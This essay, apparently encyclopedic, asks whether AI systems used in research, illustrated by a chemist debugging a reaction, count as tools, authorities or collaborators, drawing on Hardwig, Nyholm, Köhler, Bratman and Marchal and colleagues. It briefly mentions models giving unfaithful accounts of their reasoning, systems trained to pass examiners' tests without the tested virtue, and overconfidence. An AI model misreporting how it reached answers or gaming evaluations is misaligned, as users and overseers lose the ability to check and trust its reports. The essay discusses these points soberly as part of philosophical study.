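# When AI systems count as epistemic collaborators rather than tools

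## Tools, authorities and collaborators in inquiry

An epistemic collaborator contributes questions, reasons or claims to a shared inquiry, and the other participants can challenge and revise those contributions. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge, belief, evidence or understanding. Until recently, only people were candidates for this role. Researchers now also use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to search literature, propose hypotheses and interpret data, and opinions differ on what to call these systems. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) presents advanced AI as a potential "powerful partner for scientists". The philosopher Carissa Véliz wrote in 2021 that algorithms are "nothing but tools", one of several such verdicts in Sparrow and Flenady's *The Testimony Gap* (2025). The disagreement is partly about what the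 systems do and partly about what a collaborator has to be.

### One chemist, three uses

A chemist trying to join two molecules might use an AI system in three ways, which we can call the conversion, the diagnosis and the argument.

Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to convert 5 milligrams per millilitre into millimoles per litre. The compound has a molar mass of 250 grams per mole, so the answer is 20, and she could have worked it out on paper in the time it took to type the request. If the figure is wrong and she ruins a batch, her colleagues will blame her for not checking, or perhaps the company that made the software. Here the system is a tool, or instrument, meaning something a person uses to reach an end and for whose results the user or maker is responsible.

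Suppose a chemist's reaction has failed. She uploads the mass spectra to an AI system, which answers that the copper catalyst destroyed one of the starting materials before it could react. She cannot read spectra this messy and has nobody to ask, so she accepts the answer and changes the catalyst. She is treating the system as an epistemic authority, a source whose judgment others have reason to defer to on some subject, whether or not she actually has such a reason.

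In the argument, she suspects that moisture spoiled the reaction, and the system proposes adding an oxidant. She objects that a strong oxidant would attack the solvent. The next answer drops the strong oxidants, keeps the weak ones, and adds that moisture alone cannot explain why the carefully dried batch failed too. She concedes the point. They end up with a hypothesis that neither put forward at the start: a weak oxidant keeps the copper working, and water does harm only once the oxidant runs out. Here the system looks like a collaborator. (Whether "proposes" is literally true of a machine is one of the things in dispute. For now the verb describes the pattern of the exchange.)

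Collaboration, unlike deference to an authority, requires that either side can successfully challenge the other. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, contrasts a conversation with an expert with "a dialogue among equals". A layman may raise objections, but only the expert can judge whether they are any good. The chemist is in the layman's position in the diagnosis, but in the argument she can tell a good reply from a bad one, and her point about the solvent changes the hypothesis. Collaboration does not require full equality, since doctoral students collaborate with their supervisors.

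The same software can serve as a tool, an authority and a collaborator in one afternoon, so its role depends on how people use it. Similarly, in *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction*, Yang and Ma (2026) drew on interviews with 31 academics to identify five kinds of relationship to AI, including "instrumental reliance", "co-agency collaboration" and "authority displacement". They found that these relationships shifted with the practice at hand.

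### Three questions that come apart

Someone who asks whether the chemist's system is a collaborator could be asking any of three questions. The first is when people and institutions treat an AI system as a partner. This is a question about attribution, which means giving someone or something a role or credit, whether or not it is deserved. The second is about warrant, which is what makes an attribution justified rather than just common. The third is whether the chemist and the system form a joint knower, so that together they know something neither knows alone.

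How an exchange feels to the user does not settle whether the AI system was a collaborator. Suppose a chemist who works late uses a courteous system for a month of unit conversions and starts to say "we" about everything on her bench. She is treating the system as a partner, but unit conversions don't warrant that. Now suppose she and the system have an argument in which its point about the dried batch changes her mind and her point about the solvent changes the proposal. Afterward, she tells her group that she looked a few things up with some software. She doesn't call the system a collaborator, although if anything an AI system does could warrant that title, this exchange did.

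Whether there is a joint knower is also a separate question from whether there is collaboration. If the hypothesis from the argument turns out to be false, then nobody knew it, alone or jointly, because knowledge requires truth. But any collaboration that took place was still real. Two human colleagues can also argue a question through until each has all the evidence, in which case there are two knowers and no need to posit a third, joint one.

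### Relying on what one cannot check

The diagnosis is a case of epistemic dependence, which means relying on someone else's word or work for a belief whose grounds one cannot check oneself. In Hardwig's analysis, expert A has evidence for a proposition p. Layman B has none, but has good reasons to think that A has good reasons for believing p. Hardwig argues that B is then rational in believing p too, even if B has not done the inquiry, could never become competent to do it, cannot assess A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. Otherwise, he argues, we would have to accept that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members become, because nobody can personally check more than a small part of what is known.

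When B believes p because B trusts A, B's reasons support the claim that A knows the subject. On Hardwig's view, they are not evidence for p itself, and the case for p grows no stronger when B finds out about A's evidence. A chain of people trusting one another has to end with somebody who has examined the evidence. Hardwig answers the objection that good grounds for trusting A must count in favour of p by introducing C, an expert with evidence against p. A's evidence weighs against C's, but B's trust in A adds no further support for p. Even if that answer fails, B's reasons still depend on A's.

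If A is an AI system, it is less clear what B has reasons to believe. Hardwig's layman trusts an expert because the expert has carried out a sustained and systematic inquiry. The chemist can have a similar basis for trust. If specialists checked the system's last two hundred readings and found nearly all of them right, she has a reason to rely on the next one. But this track record shows only that the output is reliable, not that the system *has* reasons. Reliabilists hold that reliability is enough for justification, and Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) align themselves with that view in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. Anyone who thinks an authority must understand the grounds for its own verdicts will not find a track record sufficient.

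Hardwig also says a layman may refuse to defer when the expert is biased, lying or shielding colleagues. These doubts matter less to a peer, who can test the arguments directly. The chemist should therefore worry more about a software company's interest in having people rely on its product when judging the diagnosis than when judging the argument, which the chemist can test.

Dependence also raises the question of who knows a result that people produce jointly. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team measured some 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they were after. No single person could have done the work, and many of the authors could not have explained how the team reached a given number. Hardwig leaves two options. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or the community is the knower, and its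 members may say only "We know that p". The second option preserves the old idea that a knower understands the proposition and has the evidence for it, but it means that no individual person is the knower. Everyone in Hardwig's community is human, and he gives no argument about whether software could be a member.

### Agency and responsibility

An epistemic agent pursues knowledge as a goal, which a thermometer does not do, however reliable it is. Gunn and Lynch (2021), in *The Internet and Epistemic Agency*, describe epistemic agency as a capacity to take responsibility for one's own mental states where they bear on knowledge, and for one's wider contributions to the epistemic environment. In the narrow sense, an agent reflects on its own beliefs and revises them, as the chemist does when she gives up the idea that moisture explains everything. In the broad sense, an agent changes what others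 know or how they judge evidence, as she does if she publishes the result or persuades her field to stop trusting yields from very small samples.

AI systems meet the broad sense far more easily than the narrow one. If a thousand chemists take a system's good advice about oxidants, chemists know more than they did. The narrow sense requires beliefs and some capacity to step back from them. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) reports doubts about whether a system without human-like understanding could qualify, and whether anything incapable of intentional action is an agent at all. Marchal and colleagues leave the narrow question open and define an epistemic AI agent by what it does. They describe epistemic agency as the ability to bring about epistemic change in a goal-directed way. This leaves out the responsibility in Gunn and Lynch's definition, so a system could qualify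 without taking responsibility for the beliefs it changes.

Responsibility for a claim covers both answerability and accountability, which are easily confused. Answerability is the ability to give reasons for a claim, defend it under challenge and withdraw it when it fails. Accountability means that others can hold one to account for an error and that one then bears the consequences. The terms come from moral philosophy. Shoemaker's (2011) *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* treats them as distinct conceptions of responsibility. On his account, people are answerable when they are open to assessment of the reasons they take to justify their acts, and accountable when they are open to sanction, which can range from expressed resentment to much worse. His examples include a husband who disappoints his wife by giving her her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and another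 whose wife comes at him with a golf club because he has had several affairs.

In a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) argues that both husbands are simply answerable and that the second has done something worse. If the wife who received the unwanted flowers finally loses her temper, nothing about her husband has changed, so her anger cannot have changed the kind of responsibility he has.

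Smith may well be right about husbands. But both husbands in the examples can give reasons and can suffer for having had bad ones, so the examples do not test what happens when only one of those abilities is present. An AI system may have only the first. The chemist's system can give grounds for blaming the copper catalyst, respond to an objection and retract the diagnosis. But if the diagnosis was wrong and set the laboratory back three months, there is no one inside the software to dismiss, sue or shame, and the consequences fall on the chemist, her employer or the maker. So the system might be answerable without being accountable. It might not even be answerable, because on Smith's account an answer has to express the agent's own evaluation of reasons, and a fluent retraction could be mere text.

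Sparrow and Flenady would not grant even that much. They take from the philosopher Robert Brandom the idea that asserting something is an act that commits the speaker to defending it. Only a being that others can hold responsible can make that commitment. They argue that machines are not such beings, so machines assert nothing, and their output gives a reason for belief only where a person accepts responsibility for it. On this view, the chemist in the diagnosis has no testimony to defer to until somebody, possibly the chemist herself, accepts that responsibility. The argument depends on an assumed link between owing a defence of one's words and being open to blame. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* leaves room to reject that link by allowing that either chatbots do not really speak or philosophers need to broaden the notion of responsibility.

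### What the systems do in research

The argument between the chemist and her system is close to what laboratories already report. In a project OpenAI described in June 2026, researchers connected its GPT-5.4 model to Maria, an AI system that runs an automated laboratory at the company Molecule.one, and asked for an improvement to one of several important classes of reaction. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and human chemists picked four from the top. One, which surprised them, was to add a mild oxidant to a coupling reaction with historically low yields. The chemists ruled out one solvent because they feared it would react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. Maria then ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, and the system proposed the second round after analysing the first. The mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated the reaction by hand, yields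 improved for 11 of 14 pairs of starting materials. Experiments disproved one of the other three proposals. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports a later project in which Maria and Google's Gemini 4 conceived and validated a new chemical process in 31 days.

The diagnosis in the example also has a real counterpart. Aspuru-Guzik (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, describes an agent that submitted its own measurement jobs to a chemical analyser, interpreted the spectra and flagged failed experiments. Organic chemists then confirmed which experiments had failed, which the chemist in the example cannot do.

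Progress is uneven across the sciences. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, cites several laboratory-confirmed findings from AI systems, but calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". Biological tests are slow and costly, whereas in mathematics a system can often check a candidate solution immediately. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey of such systems, expect AI to take on large-scale exploration and execution while people remain central to framing problems, critical judgment and accountability.

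### Three positions

On the instrument view, an AI system, however sophisticated, is a means to a person's ends and lacks something that collaborators need, such as a shared intention to act together. On the participation view, a system takes part in an inquiry if it contributes reasons and revises them under challenge, regardless of what happens inside it. On the joint-knower view, the human and the AI system should be studied as a single hybrid epistemic agent, which may know what neither knows alone.

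Defenders of all three views could agree on every line of the transcript from the chemist's argument. They would still disagree about whether the system gave up a claim when it dropped the strong oxidants, since giving up a claim may require having once believed it. They would also disagree about whether a party that suffers no consequences for its mistakes can owe anyone a defence of what it says. If the experiment confirms the hypothesis, defenders of the instrument view would credit the knowledge to the chemist, who used a very good tool to get it, while defenders of the joint-knower view would credit it to the pair. Defenders of the participation view could say either, because a party can take part in an inquiry without knowing its result.

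## The view that AI systems are instruments

An AI system that chooses its own steps is harder to classify as an instrument than a pipette is, because it looks like an agent, something that pursues goals based on what it detects about its surroundings. Defenders of the instrument view could deny that such systems are agents. Their stronger defence, which comes from a dispute about car crashes, is to grant that the systems are agents and argue that people can use an agent as an instrument.

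### Nyholm: the machine acts with its supervisor

In 2016, one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a bus, and a man died when his Tesla, on autopilot, failed to detect a truck. Google accepted some of the responsibility, while Tesla expressed sympathy but said that the customer is always in control and responsible. Some philosophers feared that nobody would be responsible for such crashes, because a machine cannot bear responsibility but acts too independently for any human to bear it. Nyholm (2017) replies in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that the machine acts together with the people who supervise it, not independently.

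Nyholm sorts agents by what they can do. The simplest pursue a goal within a limited domain, guided by representations of their surroundings. More advanced agents also follow rules, and some do so under an authority that can stop them or take over, which Nyholm calls supervised and deferential agency. Responsible agents can also understand criticism of their conduct and defend or change it. An automated car drives to a destination, obeys traffic rules and yields control to a driver or an engineer, so it has supervised agency. It cannot discuss its reasons, so it is not a responsible agent. A small child has much the same kind of agency, but in many more domains.

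A supervised agent may still act alone. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is playing on her own initiative. But if a parent tells her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, Nyholm counts the gardening as something they do together, even if the child does most of the work, because the parent set the goal. Somebody else also sets a car's goal, such as going to the grocery store, and can intervene, so the driving is a collaboration with that person.

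Nyholm uses the example of a bank robbery to show that the human can be responsible even when the machine does most of the work. An adult starts the robbery and supervises it, ready to give orders, while a child holds the gun and does nearly everything else. They rob the bank together, and the adult is the one to blame. A human who supervises an automated car is in the adult's position. If the manufacturer monitors the car and keeps updating its software to suit the company's idea of good driving, the engineers are in that position too.

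This test for collaboration requires very little of the junior party. A shepherd and a sheepdog also pass it, because the dog works toward the shepherd's goal, follows rules and stops at a whistle.

### Köhler: the human uses an agent

*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) accepts most of this, including that the machines are agents. The paper assumes a functionalist theory of mind, on which a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in silicon or in a brain. A system then has intentions if it has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to act when the two don't match. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, has intentions in this sense because it represents the position on the board, has the goal of winning, and makes moves that tend to lead to a win. Köhler classes it with animals and children as a minimal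 agent, meaning one that lacks whatever it takes to be morally responsible.

Köhler also agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in each case. They disagree over the word "together". Two people who happen to walk down the same street side by side are not taking a walk together. On every account of joint action that Köhler considers, they lack a shared intention, because they do not intend that *they* walk. Philosophers disagree about what a shared intention is, and whether a machine can share one depends on who is right.

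John Searle treats "we intend" as a basic biological state that can't be analysed into what each person intends separately. Because the state is biological, machines can't have it. Margaret Gilbert explains shared intention by joint commitment, which obliges each person to the others to do their part in the activity and entitles them to expect the same in return. If two people are walking together and one turns for home without a word, the other has a right to complain. Gilbert does not take these obligations to be moral, but Köhler argues that only agents with the capacities of moral agents can have them, which also excludes AI systems.

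Michael Bratman's theory is less demanding, because it builds a shared intention out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. Suppose Anna and Ben are going to cook dinner. They share an intention to do so if they meet these conditions:

- **Intention.** Anna intends that they cook dinner, and so does Ben.
- **Meshing plans.** Each intends that they do it because of both their intentions, and by way of detailed plans that mesh. Anna wants fish and Ben wants to spend under £20, and their plans mesh if they can buy fish for less than that.
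- **Mutual responsiveness.** Each adjusts to the other as the plans develop. If the fish turns out to cost £30, they both think again.
- **Common knowledge.** All of this is in the open between them. Each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Köhler thinks this theory gives Nyholm the best chance, since nothing in it rules out minimal agents in principle. But in the case of the automated car, one could say either that the passenger and the car each intend that they drive home, or that the car intends to reach an address and the passenger intends to use the car to get there. The car still does its job if only the second description is true. So a machine can have all the supervised agency that Nyholm describes without doing anything together with anyone.

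Nyholm had in mind hierarchies in which one party is in command, whereas Anna and Ben are equals. Köhler answers with Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's theory to chains of command, in which subordinates adopt orders as parts of their own plans. Even in a chain of command, the commander and subordinate must both intend that the two of them perform the action, but the car drives just as well without any such intention.

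Köhler concludes that the human is using the car as an instrument, much as people ride horses or send dogs to find drugs. These animals are agents, but if a police dog mauls a bystander, we ask whether the trainer trained it well and warned the buyer of the risks, and whether the handler took care. Designers and users of AI are under similar but stricter norms because they have more control. (Legal rules that classify AI as a tool also leave responsibility with people.) Köhler sees no moral difference between using a dog with a 5% chance of harming a bystander and using a randomised machine with the same chance. Unpredictability does not excuse the user. If nobody can tell what an armed robot will do, deploying it is reckless. If the risk was low and everyone took due care, any resulting harm is an accident.

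The view that AI systems are instruments is much harder to refute than the claim that AI is "just" a tool. Showing that a system has goals, learns or surprises its user does not refute it, because a horse does all of that and can still be used as an instrument.

However, the argument shows only that supervised agency is not enough for collaboration, and Köhler expects shared intention to be absent from most uses of AI, but not necessarily all. Using someone's skill also doesn't rule out collaborating with them. A professor who hires a postdoc to run the mass spectrometer is using the postdoc's skill, but the two may also be working on a problem together. Whether a use of AI counts as collaboration therefore depends on whether there is a shared intention, which can differ from case to case.

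### Bratman's conditions in the chemist's argument

If the chemist and the system did anything together when they argued about the failed reaction, it was finding out why it failed.

The first question is whether the chemist and the system each intended that *they* find out. Perhaps the chemist only intended to find out with the system's help, as she might with a reference book, while the system aimed at a good answer to each message. Köhler describes the passenger and the car this way, and the description fits every line of the transcript. But a similar description could fit a conversation with a human consultant who cares only about the fee. A colleague shows that he shares the chemist's aim mostly by what he does outside the conversation. For example, he rings the next morning because he has thought of another test, or he admits to a result that refutes his own idea. If functionalism is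 right, a system with enough dispositions like these would have the intention too, whatever it is made of, but the system in the example does nothing until the chemist writes to it.

The chemist's plans and the AI system's do come to mesh. A strong oxidant would have attacked the solvent, and once she objects, only weak oxidants are left. But Bratman also requires that each party go along partly *because of* the other's intention. If the chemist regards the system's replies as mere output, she is not responding to an intention, any more than she would be if she changed her plans because of the weather.

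The exchange is strongest in mutual responsiveness, since each side's points change what the other says next. But mutual responsiveness is not enough for a shared aim, because chess players respond to each other at every move while each tries to wreck the other's plan.

Common knowledge requires both parties to know that each intends them to find out the answer. Seeing the whole conversation doesn't guarantee this. A chemist who doubts that the system intends anything doesn't know that it has this intention, even if it does. For sceptical users, the condition therefore fails on the human side, however good the system is.

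On Gilbert's theory, the exchange falls far short of collaboration. If the chemist closed her laptop halfway through and went home, few people would think she owed the software an explanation, though she would owe one to a human colleague. If the service went down mid-argument, she would complain to the company.

### The argument from design

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson reach a similar conclusion from the fact that people design and sell AI systems. *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), published by CASSIS, a centre at the University of Bonn, summarises their argument. They hold that calling something collaboration assumes parties of similar status, capable of comparable forms of intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. An AI system may have a good deal of freedom in how it achieves its ends, but at least one human always chooses those ends, and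 that human's interests may differ from the user's.

Nyholm drew the opposite conclusion from almost the same fact, arguing that the car collaborates with people because they set its goals. Evans, Robbins and Bryson hold that a machine that gets its goals from people is not their peer. Perhaps the origin of a goal supports neither conclusion. A doctoral student may get her topic from a supervisor and still make it her own. It seems to matter more that she can question the topic and drop it if it turns out to be bad.

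An artefact's owners, though, can change its goals directly. The chemist's university can move a colleague to another project or dismiss him, but it can't change what he cares about overnight. The company that makes her AI system could retrain it to favour a partner firm's reagents, and she might not notice. Evans, Robbins and Bryson also argue that AI in the workplace is mainly an extension of capital, not of labour, and that employers will probably own and operate most people's AI "co-workers". Respect for human dignity and transparency may then require a sharp distinction between real and fake peers.

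This is a good reason to tell the chemist who makes the product she is arguing with, but a weaker reason to deny that she and the product inquired together. A sales engineer on commission can help a customer find the cause of a fault, and we would say they worked together even if the customer ought to know about the commission.

The worry that words like "co-worker" mislead people has some support. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, reports research from Boston University suggesting that when companies sell AI agents as digital employees, people who work with them may catch fewer mistakes and more readily shift accountability away from themselves. That is a reason for employers to avoid the label, but it doesn't settle whether the label is ever accurate.

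### Weaker conditions for acting together

Köhler says that the adult bank robber uses the child as an instrument, which sounds right. But suppose a father and his three-year-old bake a cake. She is a minimal agent, he supervises, and the cake was his idea. Children of that age typically fail tests of whether they understand that others can hold false beliefs, so she probably doesn't know that he knows what she intends. Yet it would be odd to say that he is merely using her. If they are baking together, Bratman's conditions are too strict as a general account of joint action.

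Anna Strasser has proposed weaker conditions for joint action. *From tools to social agents* argues that different kinds of agent can have the necessary social abilities in different forms, and that joint action can therefore be asymmetric. *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?* (Strasser 2024) lists what an asymmetric joint action between a human and a machine would need. Both must be minimal agents. They must coordinate, which takes some ability to anticipate what the other will do next and some exchange of social information. There must also be a minimal sense of commitment. An expectation about the partner or a motivation to do one's part is enough, and in the most minimal case only the human has this sense of commitment. *Quasi-Sociality* (Strasser and Schwitzgebel 2023) discusses whether future language models might be junior participants in such joint actions, which would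 fall between tool use and proper social interaction.

The chemist's argument would probably qualify. She expects relevant replies, and the system's answers take account of what she is likely to need.

One defense of the instrument view is that AI systems lack the emotions that children and animals have. Franda and Sansò (2025), in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, think that in-between sociality suits children and animals because their emotions help them connect with others. They propose calling AI systems non-social agents, which act with purpose but cannot enter genuine social relations. This may be right about friendship. It is less clear why working out what went wrong in an experiment should require an emotional connection, since two chemists who dislike each other could do it by letter.

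Instrumentalists have a better answer if they question the one-sided commitment. A sailor may feel committed to an old boat, expect a lot of it and grieve when it sinks, but these are facts about the sailor. If commitment on the human side is enough, only the other conditions can distinguish partners from tools. A navigation app anticipates where its driver will turn and sends useful information, and an instrumentalist can still call it a convenient tool. Strasser could ask what the three-year-old has that the app lacks, and the obvious reply is that the child wants there to be a cake.

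### Agents that state their plans

Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, believe that people and machines can act jointly in a minimal way, but they also see a problem about ends. Following Bratman, they say that two people making hollandaise sauce are not truly collaborating if one is doing it at gunpoint. Collaborators have to intend the end, and it isn't clear that any existing AI system can. A machine may be so expert about means that the human defers to it completely, but a designer or user supplies its ends, and it cannot compare or reconsider them. They quote Daniel Dennett on Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dennett wrote that if Watson could ever enter fully into the human practice of giving and evaluating reasons, it would "cease to be merely a tool and become a colleague".

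Köhler (2020) discussed cars and game programs. Bieber and Unruh (2025) use the term "artificial colleagues" for AI agents that formulate plans, pursue actions and interact with workers. The system in OpenAI's chemistry project planned a second round of reactions from the results of the first. An agent like this can write out its plan before it starts and change it when a chemist objects. It appears to meet Bratman's conditions of meshing plans and mutual responsiveness, and a written plan that both parties can consult provides some common knowledge. It also resembles Shapiro's subordinate, who incorporates orders into their own plan. It may also fit Nyholm's description of a responsible agent, which can understand criticism and defend or change what it does, although some philosophers deny that a language model can defend a claim.

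Such agents also weaken Köhler's argument from the car. A car can do its whole job without representing the trip as a joint task with its passenger. An agent that spends a month on a project with a chemist has to keep track of which experiments are hers, what she is waiting for and what would count as success. But tracking a joint task doesn't require intending that it succeed, since scheduling software also tracks who is doing what and has no stake in the outcome.

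People and machines can now also supervise each other. In *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, Cañas (2022) writes from the field of human factors, which studies how people work with machines. Cañas holds that some machines with cognitive functions are collaborators rather than tools, and that collaborators supervise each other. The chemist's system does this when it catches her mistake about moisture. People may be the weaker supervisors, because they are bad at monitoring machines. In an experiment that Cañas describes, drivers reacted faster and more accurately to an alarm that required them to take the wheel than to one that required them to judge whether the car was correcting its own error. Poor human monitoring is a bigger problem for Nyholm, whose account depends on somebody being ready to step in, than for Köhler, who can hold responsible whoever chose to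 use a machine that nobody can supervise properly.

The intention condition remains the most disputed. A system may write "let's find out why this failed", but it could have learned the phrase from human text without having any such aim. Better evidence would come from what the agent does when following its instructions would not serve the aim. Suppose the chemist asks for a plot of yield against temperature, and the data indicate that somebody mislabelled the samples. An agent that is trying to find out why the reaction failed would mention the labels, even if the mistake undermines its own hypothesis, while one that only follows requests would just draw the plot. A single case would not prove much, since a designer can train a system to report mislabelled samples, but a functionalist would find it hard to dismiss a wide enough range of them. Strasser and Wilby doubted that machines would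 soon evaluate their own ends, because they thought this would take artificial general intelligence. Their prediction about technology does not show that a machine could never share an end.

Someone who bases the instrument view on Bratman's theory therefore has to keep checking it against new systems. Gilbert's theory is a more secure basis, because an agent could become very good at pursuing the chemist's question without her owing it anything. But it sets a very demanding standard for collaboration. She could argue with a system every day for a year, and repeatedly change her mind because of the reasons it gave, without their ever having inquired into anything together.

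## The view that AI systems take part in inquiry by what they do

A person who argued with a chemist every day for a year, and often changed the chemist's mind, would normally count as a participant in her research. On the participation view, an AI system that did the same would also count, regardless of its intentions or obligations to her. Contributions and responses to objections are easier to investigate than shared intention because researchers can observe and test behaviour. The obvious worry is that a system might behave like a participant without really being one.

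### An agent defined by its effects

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research define an epistemic AI agent as one that can pursue epistemic goals, such as acquiring information or avoiding error, without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the epistemic environment outside itself. An agent that tests a hypothesis overnight and adds the result to a database other chemists use would meet both conditions. In their view, an agent's effect on people and other agents is what matters for ethics and safety, not whether it has justified beliefs.

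Marchal and colleagues draw on reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this view, someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that a cup is on the table, even if she knows no optics and could not prove to a sceptic that her eyes are reliable. Similarly, they hold that an AI system can give justified outputs without understanding truth or intending anything, so long as it reliably tracks the truth.

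Reliabilism explains why the chemist may believe the system's output, but not why the system would be more than a good source. Eyes are reliable too, and they don't take part in inquiry.

The two-part definition also fails to pick out collaborators. The system in the chemist's argument does nothing until she writes to it, so it arguably fails the first part. An agent that rewrote a thousand encyclopaedia entries overnight and never answered a complaint would meet both parts. Marchal and colleagues distinguish inquiries that people lead, using AI systems as "tools or collaborators", from a possible future in which the systems pursue knowledge independently. On their account, a system could become less of a collaborator as it becomes more of an epistemic agent.

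### Competence, falsifiability and virtue

They say such an agent would be trustworthy on three grounds, which come closer to what one wants from a colleague: demonstrated competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour.

Competence is the easiest to check. The chemist can give the system spectra from reactions that specialists have already explained, include some chosen to mislead it, and count the errors. Marchal and colleagues want each field to agree on a pass mark before people deploy such systems widely. Where there are no known answers, they would test whether the system can distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and whether it can explain why experts disagree. They also want the tests to continue over time, to check, for example, that a system that learns there is a new pope revises its account of the Catholic Church's views on certain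 issues. If a system's knowledge exceeds that of its examiners, the examiners would instead have to judge whether its reasoning is consistent and its claims are plausible and testable.

Falsifiability means that the system presents its claims so that others can prove them wrong. For the copper diagnosis, it would list the peaks it relied on, report how much weight it gave to any that pointed the other way, and name a result that would refute the diagnosis. For example, the chemist could run the reaction without copper and find that the starting material disappears just as fast.

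It is harder to check whether the stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports the steps that produced the answer. Models sometimes write out a plausible argument for an answer they reached some other way. The chemist could alter the peak that the system called decisive and see whether the diagnosis changes. Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal states to find out which ones affected the answer, but Marchal and colleagues caution that these methods may not work on the largest models.

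Virtuous behaviour includes truthfulness, humility about the limits of one's knowledge and readiness to revise. Marchal and colleagues take an openly functionalist view, on which a system that reliably behaves in these ways does the job of an honest and humble person, whatever is going on inside it. Some of this behaviour can be measured. For example, if a system assigns 90% confidence to each of a hundred claims, about ninety should be true. Marchal and colleagues report that models tend to be overconfident. But a virtue has to hold up in situations that nobody planned, and a company can train its system on just the kind of cases that examiners use, so good test results may not show that the system has the virtue.

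A pocket calculator could pass a test of competence, but falsifiability and readiness to revise would distinguish a participant from a good instrument. Both concern what happens when somebody disagrees.

### Authority without beliefs

Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) extends functional reasoning to authority. It addresses a problem that Mizrahi sets out in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025). On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does. If language models have no beliefs, they know nothing, so they can't be authorities. Yet people relate to them much as they do to experts. Users know less about the subject, can't follow how the system reached its answer, and defer to it anyway. So we have to deny that AI systems are authorities, grant that they have beliefs or similar states, or change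 the definition of authority.

Hauswald changes the definition so that deferring to an AI system means treating its outputs as indicators of truth that are strong enough for the user to believe what they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition would make tree rings an authority, because they are a very good indicator of a tree's age. Hauswald could restrict the definition to sources that, like experts, answer questions across a whole subject. This would exclude tree rings but might still include a good encyclopaedia.

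One of Mizrahi's two other objections is that language models are "bullshit machines", which produce text without regard for whether it is true, so their outputs don't deserve epistemic respect. Hauswald replied in the same journal, the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, under the title *Why Shouldn't There Be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is fair, because a thermometer has no regard for the truth either, and people are right to trust its readings. We are suspicious of people who don't care about the truth because they tend to say false things. If somebody has measured how often a machine is wrong, we don't need to guess its reliability from whether it cares about the truth.

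Mizrahi also objects that language models can't take responsibility for their output. This objection is harder to answer, since we can know a model's error rate without knowing whom to hold accountable for its next error.

Even if Hauswald is right, and the chemist who accepts the copper diagnosis is deferring to a genuine authority, she isn't collaborating with it. Bell describes two views of deference. On the pre-emption view, which Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, the authority's judgment replaces the layperson's own reasons, so the chemist should set aside her suspicion about moisture and has nothing to contribute. On the total evidence view, the authority's judgment is one consideration among others, so she can keep her suspicion. But this view concerns only what she should believe, while in a collaboration her suspicion could also change what the other party says.

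Authority and collaboration can even conflict. If a system reads spectra correctly 99% of the time and a researcher does so 60% of the time, she has little reason to dispute its reading of a spectrum. She might still correct it about what happened on her own bench.

### Whether a machine can testify

Many philosophers deny that machines can tell people things, as an authority does. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, describe the claim that only humans can testify as a standard view in epistemology. Elizabeth Fricker, who defends a version of it, notes that we don't count a fuel gauge as testifying to how much fuel is left. She calls automated station announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making statements but aren't. Marchal and colleagues cite Fricker (2025) among the works that deny AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative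 intentions in the way humans do.

Fricker nevertheless allows that people can learn from fake testimony. A traveller who discovers that a machine is announcing the departures still has her grounds for believing them, because the announcement relays what somebody at the airport knows. This reasoning doesn't obviously apply to the copper diagnosis, which nobody knew until the system produced it.

Jennifer Lackey has argued that hearers can learn something from a speaker who doesn't know it. In her example, as retold on the blog sotto voce, Bertha's beliefs about the animals she sees are wrong, but her statements about them are reliably right. When she says that she saw a deer, her neighbour Henry comes to know that there was a deer, although Bertha doesn't believe it. If Lackey is right, people can learn from a source that doesn't believe what it says.

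Ernest Sosa goes further and treats testimony as another instrument, because he thinks both give knowledge by reliably indicating the truth. Freiman and Miller object that testimony in general isn't reliable, since people say many false things, and that instruments are reliable because people keep them reliable. Even standard time comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, none of them perfectly stable, which scientists compare and recalibrate when they drift apart.

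Marchal and colleagues cite Freiman and Miller on the sceptical side, but Freiman and Miller propose that machines give "quasi-testimony", which differs from human testimony in four ways. In 2020 they wrote that machine assertion is never imaginative or playful, and that it follows a script and can't easily switch contexts. Those two differences no longer hold for language models. The other two are that machines make different kinds of mistakes from people, and that a human testifier has moral worth.

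Bell would rather have philosophers model an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier, wherever the differences don't affect the question, than redefine anything. A layperson could then choose between two AI systems much as she would between two experts, by checking their track records, their possible biases and whether other sources agree. The method is less useful for deciding whether a system is a collaborator, because some of the differences Bell lists, such as sincerity and vulnerability to the consequences of one's judgments, are what people disagree about.

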